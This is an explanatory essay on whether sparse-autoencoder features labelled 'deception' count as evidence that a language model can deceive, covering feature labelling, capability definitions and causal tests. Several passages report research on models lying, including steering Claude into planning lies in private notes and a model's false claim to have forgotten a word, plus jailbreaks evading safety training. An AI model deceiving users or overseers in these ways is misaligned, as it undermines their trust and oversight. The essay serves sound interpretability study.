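# When can a single interpretability feature count as evidence of a model capability?

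## How features are found inside a neural network

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent. One common approach uses an analysis tool to find *features*, which are single units that respond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. People often cite a feature as a sign of what the model can do because it comes from inside the model and has a readable label.

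Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of open models, has a page for feature 18953 in layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The feature is one of 131,072 that an analysis extracted from that layer, and it is labeled "deception". The page is weak evidence that the model can deceive, though the model may well be able to. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, generated the label from the text on which the feature was most active. Crime novels and news reports about fraud could produce such a feature in a model that never misled anyone.

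*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported features for lying and power-seeking in one of Anthropic's commercial models, but warned against inferring capabilities from such features. A model may know about lies without being capable of lying, and may be capable of lying without ever doing it. A model may also lie without activating the features one would expect. In preliminary experiments, *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that most features labelled as deception did not activate while a model lied in a game. The inference still matters for current systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The strength of such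 evidence depends first on how researchers identify features in a network's activations and label them.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers that researchers call the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the list holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 36 layers. After the last layer, the model compares the list with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the higher that token's score (its *logit*) and the more likely the model is to produce it next.

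An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes between its input and its output. A list of 4,096 numbers can also be treated as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions, which is why researchers in this field so often write about directions.

Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The MLP consists of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

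Neurons are convenient to study because they are built into the network and anyone can record when they fire. But many of them respond to several unrelated things, so an observer learns very little from seeing that one of these neurons is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

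The usual explanation is a hypothesis called superposition, which not everyone accepts in full. It assumes that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, which need not line up with individual neurons. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. A network could therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them. The interference stays low if the concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at any one time. For example, most text contains neither Korean nor HTTP requests, and hardly any contains both.

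Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent neurons from responding to several unrelated situations by training a network in which only a few neurons can fire at once. They abandoned the approach, and a small calculation of theirs shows why. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must handle four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but divides its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always divides its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors neurons that respond to more than one situation, even where superposition is impossible, so researchers leave the network as it is and separate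 the feature directions after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the language model, which stays fixed. The SAE learns to convert each activation, x, into a much longer list of numbers, most of which should be zero, and then to reconstruct x from that list. Each number on the list is the strength of one feature.

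The first half, the encoder, computes the strengths:

f = ReLU(W x + b)

W is a table of weights with one row per feature, and b holds one adjustable offset per feature. Multiplying a row by x measures how far the activation points in the direction that the row picks out. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

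x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here c is a constant vector, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that this feature contributes when it is active. The number of features, m, is larger than the number of entries in x, commonly by a factor of 8 to 64. Training adjusts W, b, c and all the directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a very large number of activations:

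loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on feature strength, weighted by λ. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off in choosing λ: a high value turns off so many features that information is lost, while a low value leaves too many active to interpret. The formula assumes that every direction has length one. Without that condition, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

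In a small example, an activation has two numbers and an SAE has three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The first feature corresponds to Arabic script, the second to computer code and the third to cooking. Each row of W equals the matching direction, and b and c are zero. Suppose a recipe produces the activation (−1.2, −1.6). The encoder computes −1.2 for the first feature, −1.6 for the second, and (−0.6)(−1.2) + (−0.8)(−1.6) = 2 for the third. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves f = (0, 0, 2). The decoder then returns 2 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6), which matches the original activation exactly. The one concept present moved both numbers in the activation well away from zero, but only the cooking feature is active in the SAE.

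The strengths (0.6, 0.8, 3) would also rebuild the same activation exactly, but they add up to 4.4, while those in the first answer add up to 2. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.44 instead of 0.2, so training favours the first answer, which has only one active feature.

In the same example, reconstruction fails when Arabic script and cooking occur together, each at strength 1. Their directions add up to (0.4, −0.8), so the encoder computes a strength of 0.4 for each, and the decoder returns (0.16, −0.32). Two numbers can carry three concepts only if concepts whose directions partly cancel rarely occur together.

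An SAE learns whatever directions let it rebuild the activations using only a few at a time. Its loss doesn't measure what a direction means or what the language model goes on to do with the activation. Researchers therefore have to check afterwards whether a direction corresponds to a *concept*, the thing in the text or the task that people want to talk about. For this reason, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) calls the learned units "latents" and keeps the word "feature" for the concepts that the model is thought to represent. Most of the literature uses "feature" for the learned unit.

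Newer SAEs have mostly replaced the penalty on feature strength, because it makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are active. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, set activations below it to zero, and penalise the number of active features. Both designs separate choosing which features are active from estimating how strong they are. A related tool, the transcoder, takes an MLP's input and learns to reproduce its output from a few active features. It therefore approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. This makes transcoders useful for tracing how features in different layers affect one another.

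### How a feature gets its label

A newly trained SAE has thousands or millions of features, identified only by number. The most direct way to name a feature is to run a large body of text through the language model and read the passages on which the feature is most active. A second method is to multiply the feature's decoder direction by the model's stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The results show which tokens the feature makes more or less likely in the model's output when it is active.

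In a favourable case the two methods agree. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature whose most active passages were in Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was weakly active to 98% where it was strongly active. The tokens it promoted were mostly Arabic characters and the fragments the model combines to form them. A search through the model's neurons found nothing comparable, with Arabic script appearing only once among the neurons' top twenty passages.

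The Llama feature labelled "deception" looks much less tidy. It is active on 0.025% of tokens, and the tokens it promotes most include "Chart", "DECLARE", "plag" and "Alphabet", all with tiny weights. That doesn't prove the label wrong. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, where a feature acts almost directly on the output. Layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B is followed by about twenty more layers, and a direct comparison with the vocabulary may not show how the feature affects the output through them. But it does mean that the only evidence for the label is the text that activates the feature.

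Reading passages by hand is slow, so researchers use language models to label features. The labelling model receives text on which a feature is active and writes a short description of the common pattern. Bricken and colleagues tested each description by having Anthropic's model Claude use it to predict how strongly the feature would fire on each token of new text, without seeing any true values. Claude made 540 predictions per feature, across 60 snippets of nine tokens. Half of the snippets were drawn from across the feature's whole range of strengths, because a feature can follow one clear pattern when it is strongly active and a less clear one when it is weakly active. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 if the predictions put the tokens in exactly the right order and around 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the actual one.

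Features scored clearly higher than neurons. Claude also had to identify, from the description alone, which tokens a feature or neuron promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. A human judge who did not know which units were features and which were neurons also rated features as more interpretable. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the judge could not form a guess about it.

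These scores are good evidence that features are easier to describe than neurons. They are weaker evidence on the question about Llama than they seem, because the main score measures how well a description predicts where a unit fires on sampled text. A unit that fires on stories about liars could get a perfect score for the label "deception" even if the model were incapable of deceiving anybody.

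### From a one-layer model to public collections

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested SAEs on a very simple language model, with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion recorded activations and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions. It was still unclear whether these results would carry over to a model that people actually used.

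Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then in commercial use. They trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The features were often abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to text about the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAEs were trained only on text. In a random sample of features, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers, so most of them were not just copies of individual neurons. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 in the same year.

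The inventory was far from complete. The SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A concept was much more likely to have its own feature if it appeared often in the data. The researchers estimated that an SAE would need roughly a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. So failing to find a feature is poor evidence that a model lacks the corresponding knowledge.

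Few researchers now have to train SAEs themselves. On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, which has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to a million features in a single SAE. The team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Alibaba's Qwen Team followed with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with SAEs of about 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token. For Meta's Llama models, Fudan University released Llama Scope, and the company Goodfire released the SAEs described in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025). Neuronpedia hosts many of these collections, along with others for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and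 OpenAI's gpt-oss. Visitors can search more than 50 million units by the wording of their labels or by the text that activates them.

Fifty million features are too many to read one by one, so researchers usually start with a concept and look for features that match it. Templeton and colleagues wrote prompts about a topic, noted which features were active on all of them, and discarded any that also fired on unrelated prompts. *Qwen-Scope* describes a similar procedure, which compares a feature's average activity on examples with some property to its average activity on examples without it. These searches are efficient, but they return the best available match even when it is poor. Among that many features, a search for "deception" will probably find something, but the match is weak evidence about the model until someone has checked what the feature does.

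## What it means for a model to have a capability

Whether a "deception" feature is evidence that a model can deceive depends on what "can deceive" means. Developers and governments routinely test models for capabilities but mostly leave the word "capability" undefined. Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Philosophers have proposed similar analyses of human abilities since the early twentieth century. But a language model has no evident intentions, so the main difficulty is saying what would count as trying.

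### Queries, success conditions and background conditions

The claim that a model can add is too vague to test. Harding and Sharadin ask evaluators to start by specifying an *operationalisation construct*, which is a set of queries and a condition for succeeding on each. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if it outputs 57. An evaluator could try all 8,100 of these pairs, but most capabilities have too many possible queries to test every one.

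A prompt template has to turn a pair of numbers into text, such as "What is 23 + 34?", before a language model can read it. The choice of template is one of the *background conditions* of the test. Others include the tokenizer, the rule for choosing each token from the model's scores, any hidden instructions placed before the user's message, and scaffolding such as content filters and external tools. Harding and Sharadin count only the architecture and parameters as the model. They regard this as largely a matter of convention, but it affects what the model is judged capable of. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the product could not produce hate speech, but the model inside it still could. Features come from the model's activations, so they are evidence about the model in this narrow sense, and only indirectly about the product people use.

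Background conditions, such as the prompt, can greatly change a model's performance. Asking a model to reason step by step often raises its score without changing its parameters, so failure under one prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. We might therefore say that a model can do X if there are *some* background conditions under which it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use roughly this definition. It requires reliability because a program that picks every token at random will occasionally answer a sum correctly by luck, even though it can't add.

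### What counts as trying

That definition still allows coincidences. Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57. The answer is correct, but the model has only repeated a number from the prompt. If an evaluator wrote a template that put the right answer into every prompt, the model would succeed reliably.

BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using crude rules such as checking how many words the sentences shared. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote so that those rules would give the wrong answer.

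Harding and Sharadin therefore count only attempts. In their sense, a model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They suggest a behavioural test with two parts. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model told to output 57 fails the first part. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happens to say 57. A model whose sums are always one too low would pass both parts, so it would count as trying to add, even though it gets the answers wrong.

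To evaluate a model, an evaluator runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and scores the rest. Suppose a model refuses to answer 50 out of 100 sums and gets 48 of the others right. Its raw score is 48%, but it succeeds on 96% of its attempts. Discarding more outputs weakens the evidence, and attempts on only a narrow range of queries may not be strong evidence either.

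In such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest success conditions that apply to the model's internal states as well as its outputs. The model might have to represent certain properties of the input or carry out a certain kind of computation. Othello-GPT, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, could meet such a condition. It is a small network trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. It produces legal moves, which is enough to pass a purely behavioural test. A stricter test would also require its activations to record the position on the board. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the activations with near-perfect accuracy, and when they altered this record, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Under a success condition like this, a finding about the model's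 internal states can be part of what it means to have the capability.

The behavioural test has limits that its inventors acknowledge. It can't distinguish two abilities that would never lead to different outputs, and it works badly for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input is relevant. In these cases, looking inside the model may be the only way to find what best explains an output.

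An older objection to defining ability in terms of trying is that someone with a severe phobia of snakes might succeed in picking one up if they tried, but be unable to try. Philosophers call this the Lehrer–Chisholm objection, and Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, offers an explanation of why it is so powerful. Similarly, a language model could be trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. Most people would say that such a model had lost the ability, even if any attempt would succeed. Harding and Sharadin reply that they could also require some action that leads to X to be practically available to the model, meaning that the model gives it a reasonable probability. This seems sensible, though it makes ability a matter of degree.

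### Whether a test measures the right thing

A model can pass a test that has little to do with the capability the test is named after. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores are evidence about what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. Mathematics exams taken without calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score on one doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

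Psychologists divide construct validity into several kinds. A test of addition should cover the whole range of sums in question (content validity) and resemble the conditions in which people will use the model (ecological validity). Its results should agree with those of other addition tests (convergent validity) and should not simply follow the results of tests of something else, such as reading comprehension (discriminant validity).

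Bean and colleagues worked with a team of 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 articles, published between 2018 and 2024, that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Behavioural tests are therefore an imperfect standard for judging what a feature shows. But a feature used as a sign of a capability is also a measurement and has to meet the same requirements. Labelling a feature "deception" gives it what psychologists call face validity, which means only that it looks like a measure of the right thing.

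### Memorised answers and rival definitions

Some researchers prefer to define capability without reference to trying or internal states. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines it numerically: a model is capable of a task if its probability of success is above some threshold, and incapable if that probability is practically zero. The paper's evidence for incapability is 128 attempts without a correct answer. If the true success rate is p, the probability of 128 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹²⁸, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.023, so an evaluator who sees 128 failures can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 2.3%. This approach is attractive because anyone can apply it without a theory of how the model works.

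The view at the other extreme is that a capability requires the right mechanism. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. It behaves just like an adult human, but Block denied that it was intelligent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses "psychologism" for the underlying view that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Similarly, Beckmann and Queloz hold that a model has the highest form of understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. One could set the same requirement for capabilities.

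These definitions differ on whether a model that passes a test from memory has the capability being tested. Suppose a benchmark has 500 two-digit sums, and a model has memorised the answers to those and can't do any others. If the benchmark is the stated protocol, the model is capable under the purely behavioural definition. It is not capable under the mechanism view, or according to Harding and Sharadin, because it would fail on sums it had not seen. They would grant it a narrower ability in a setting where only those 500 sums came up. The problem also arises in practice, since they cite a study which found that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard dataset for testing whether models can tell causes from effects.

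Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to all 8,100 two-digit additions and recognises the question however it is worded. It would pass every behavioural test of two-digit addition, including the test for trying. An advocate of the mechanism view would still say that it can't add. Harding and Sharadin seem committed to saying that it can. They discuss a man who identifies forged Ming vases, and accept that he would have this ability even if he had memorised every Ming vase or used a rule of thumb that worked on all of them. This seems right if the question is how the model can help or harm its users. The mechanism matters more for predicting what the model will do outside the test, because a lookup table for two-digit sums doesn't contain the answers to three-digit ones.

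Real models may do something in between. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied simple arithmetic in four open models, including Llama 3 8B. They found neurons that each apply a rough rule. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68, and raises the scores of all answers in that range. Many such rules together pick out the correct answer. The researchers classified 91% of the most important neurons as applying rules of this kind, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and argue that the models add by combining the helices for the two numbers into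 one for the answer.

Anyone who requires the right mechanism must decide which of these accounts is correct, and whether a bag of heuristics is good enough, before crediting a model with the ability to do sums it gets right. Most interpretability studies don't meet this demanding standard, according to Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They argue that researchers often find a component that affects a behaviour and treat this as an explanation, without working out what the component does.

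### Four things a feature could show

Even with a definition of capability, people can mean different things when they cite a feature. They might mean that the model *registers* a concept, *knows facts* about it, *can perform* the related task, or *tends to perform* it. For example, a model registers sonnets if something inside it responds to sonnets as such. It knows facts about them if it can report that they have fourteen lines, and it can perform the task if it can write one. If it answers ordinary questions in sonnets, it also tends to perform the task.

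A feature comes closest to measuring whether a model registers a concept, and knowing a fact requires more than that. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, a model knows that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco because its weights connect a feature for the bridge to one for the city. Finding the bridge feature alone doesn't show that this connection exists.

Models can also define a concept correctly without being able to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. On the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether something was an example, compared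 with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem in it, and then correctly judged that its own lines did not rhyme. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But the results are a reason not to treat a model's good definition as proof of skill, as one reasonably might a person's. Conversely, a model can do something without being able to describe it. Othello-GPT plays legal moves but can't state the game's rules, because it can only output moves.

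*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. A system might be excellent at assigning staff to tasks but still do it badly because of a bias. The two also require different measurements. In standard models of capability, more ability always raises the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models propensities with a band, so a system can fail by being too cautious or too reckless. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity predicted differences in performance.

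### The case of lying

The example of lying in Templeton and colleagues' warning shows how much these claims can differ. They found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, manipulation and biding one's time, but they did not think the mere existence of such features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. A wide range of training text includes many stories of betrayal, so it would be odd if a model trained on it had not learned to recognise betrayal. Models were also already known to show the corresponding behaviours when users got around their safety training.

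Showing that a model *can* lie requires a test that distinguishes lies from honest mistakes, since both may produce the same false statement. Suppose an evaluator tells a model that a key is in the drawer and asks it to mislead a guard, and the model says that the key is in the cupboard. The model should name a different place if the evaluator moves the key to the cupboard, but give the same answer if only the guard's name changes. A model that always says "cupboard" fails this test. The test could also require the model's activations to encode the key's true location while the model names a false one. A feature that responds to stories about liars doesn't show that the model meets any of these conditions. Whether the model *tends* to lie is a separate question that depends on what it does in ordinary use. For that question, Templeton and colleagues thought it more useful to ask when the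 features are active than whether they exist.

Fixing the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed strength led Claude to plan, in its private notes, to lie to the user. It is debatable whether this counts as a capability of the original model. Harding and Sharadin include prompts and sampling rules among their background conditions, but do not discuss overwriting a model's activations.

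Claude 3 Sonnet also said false things without any intervention. When a user asked it to forget a word, it said it had, although its architecture makes forgetting the word impossible. After the researchers strengthened a feature for internal conflict, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. The word had been available all along, so the original claim was not a simple failure of memory. But the model may only have been giving the kind of reply that usually follows such a request, without aiming to deceive anyone. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* similarly warns that, in behavioural tests, outputs that evaluators label as deception are not automatically evidence of an intention to deceive.

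## What makes a feature evidence of a capability

A feature is evidence that a model has a capability if researchers would be more likely to find it in a model with the capability than in one without. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of finding the feature if the model has the capability, divided by the probability of finding it if the model doesn't. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means that it is evidence against the capability. Doctors interpret diagnostic tests this way, and many philosophers think that evidence supports scientific hypotheses in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains this approach in detail.

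### How much a labelled feature is worth

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 language models can deceive a user when asked to. Researchers search every model for a feature they would label "deception". They find one in 90% of the capable models and 60% of the incapable ones, which were also trained on crime novels. That makes 180 capable and 480 incapable models with the feature, so finding it raises the probability that a model is capable from 20% to about 27% (180 in 660).

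The same calculation is easier with odds. The odds of capability start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.375, or again a probability of about 27%. The feature is weak evidence because it appears in 60% of the models without the capability, compared with 90% of those with it.

A second test checks whether the feature affects the model's answers in a way that the researchers predicted. If 70% of capable models pass and only 7% of incapable ones do, the ratio is 10, so a pass raises the odds to 3.75 and the probability to about 79%. This test misses more capable models than the label did, but passing it is much stronger evidence because incapable models rarely pass.

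Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests are independent given whether the model has the capability. If the second test had asked another language model to label the same passages, the two labels would probably have agreed whether or not the model under study could deceive anyone, so their agreement would have added almost no evidence.

In this example, not finding a feature would be stronger evidence than finding one, because it would lower the probability from 20% to about 6%. But real searches miss many features, as the search for London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet did. If the researchers found a deception feature in only 60% of capable models and 40% of incapable ones, the ratio for finding it would still be 1.5, but a failed search would lower the probability only to about 14%.

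Evaluators rarely have a set of models already sorted by capability, so in practice these percentages are judgments. A control experiment can still show how easily a finding arises when what it is supposed to indicate is absent. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. Three models then chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the expert, and Eftekharizadeh examined whether the explanations still used the hint.

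In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in activation space that predicted the hint very accurately. Editing the activations along it changed the explanation more than editing along a random direction did. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels matching hints to questions and fitted a new direction in the same way, the new direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Even a direction with no information about the hint was therefore likely to have a large effect. Eftekharizadeh concluded only that use of the hint was "not established", since the model might have used it by a route the experiment didn't test.

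### Four premises

Someone who cites a feature as a sign of a capability usually relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The feature tracks the concept that its label names.
2. The feature is part of the model.
3. The model's behaviour depends on the feature.
4. That dependence belongs to a computation that succeeds across the task.

If the feature doesn't track the concept, the finding is about something else, such as the vocabulary of crime reporting. A feature that isn't part of the model may reflect patterns in the text or artifacts of the tool that found it, and could appear in a network that had learned nothing.

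A feature can also be accurate, and belong to the model, without affecting what the model does, since later layers may not use it. Even if the feature does affect behaviour, the effect may have little to do with whether the model succeeds at the task. For example, a model's lies to the guard about the key might depend on the feature only when the prompt contains the word "guard". Or the feature might make the model's answers sound evasive without making them more misleading. In both cases the feature affects behaviour, but the model lacks the general ability to deceive.

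*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and draws similar distinctions. A feature may predict the sentiment of a product review, help a researcher steer the model towards writing positive reviews, or be what the model relies on to judge sentiment. Each claim requires its own tests. The paper also grades the evidence for each kind of claim. A label based only on selected passages where the feature was active is weak evidence of the feature's meaning. The evidence is moderate if the label also predicts which unseen passages activate the feature, and stronger if the label still holds when tested against counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. By this standard, the evidence for Llama's "deception" label is weak.

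The premises about tracking and dependence have a precedent in philosophy. In 2023 Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises them, the pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The last criterion is controversial, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, but the idea behind it is still useful here. If a feature sometimes fires by mistake and the model then makes the errors one would expect, those errors are hard to explain unless the model relies on the feature.

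None of the premises has to be certain for the feature to count as evidence. Suppose a researcher has tested all four and gives each an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In that case the model has the capability, but even if a premise is false, the model may still have it by some other means, say with a probability of 20%. The overall probability is then 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.2, or about 53%. For someone who started at 20%, that is a large increase, though far from proof.

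A feature adds no evidence of a capability when behavioural tests are easy to run and interpret. The fourth premise says that the computation succeeds across the task. To know this, someone has to test the model on the task, and a model that passes has the capability whatever its features are. The feature does add evidence when the tests are hard to run or interpret, for instance when a false statement could be either a lie or an honest mistake.

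### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Whether behaviour depends on a feature is a causal question, and a label is evidence only of correlation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged such questions on a ladder with three rungs. The first, *association*, is about whether A and B go together. The second, *intervention*, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, *counterfactuals*, is about whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to language models and argues that evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next.

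Their example is refusal. On the first rung, researchers collect prompts, note which ones the model refuses, and check whether the activations at some layer predict the refusals. If they do, the researchers can say that refusal is *decodable* from that layer, meaning that an outside observer can read it off the activations. They can't conclude that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusals.

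On the second rung, researchers overwrite the activations with chosen values and see whether the model refuses more or less often. If it does, they have shown that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This doesn't show that they have found the only mechanism of refusal, because other parts of the model might have the same effect, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

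On the third rung, researchers take one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer supports a claim about that run only. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a causal model of how the parts of the network interact.

Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability experiments seldom support counterfactual claims, because researchers rarely specify what they are holding fixed. This may be too strict, since anyone with access to a network can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and everything computed before it unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network and its inputs as a complete causal model, with the activations as its variables. Rerunning the prompt does seem to show what the model would have written if that activation had been different. But it shows whether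 the model would have refused *if it had recognised the request as harmful* only if there is reason to think that changing the activation amounts to that recognition.

Labels belong on the first rung, even when they accurately predict where a feature fires on new text. Steering with a feature, or switching it off, belongs on the second. No amount of first-rung data can replace an intervention. For example, suppose two features always have equal strengths, a and b, on ordinary text, and the score of some output token always equals 2a. The model might be computing 2a, 2b or a + b, since all three formulas give the same score on every ordinary prompt. If a researcher sets the first feature to zero when both have strength 1, the score falls by 2 under the first formula, stays the same under the second and falls by 1 under the third.

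Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point: without strong assumptions about the model, observations on natural prompts don't determine the effect of moving the activations in a direction in which they never vary on those prompts. They illustrate the problem with Google's Gemma 2 9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked first for the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Switching off the feature ranked 23rd *raised* it from 34.9% to 40.3%. They picked this example afterwards, but their wider results show a similar problem. In four pairings of a model with an SAE, correlation-based predictions gave the right direction of change for 17–35% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. Predictions from the model's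 gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the activations, were right for 91–97%.

First-rung evidence can support a second-rung claim without establishing it. If a feature is active before nearly every refusal and almost never otherwise, it is more likely than a random feature to be involved in refusal, so it is worth testing. The ladder ranks experiments by the kind of question they address, not by the strength of their evidence. Evidence from a careful correlational study can have a higher likelihood ratio than evidence from a careless intervention.

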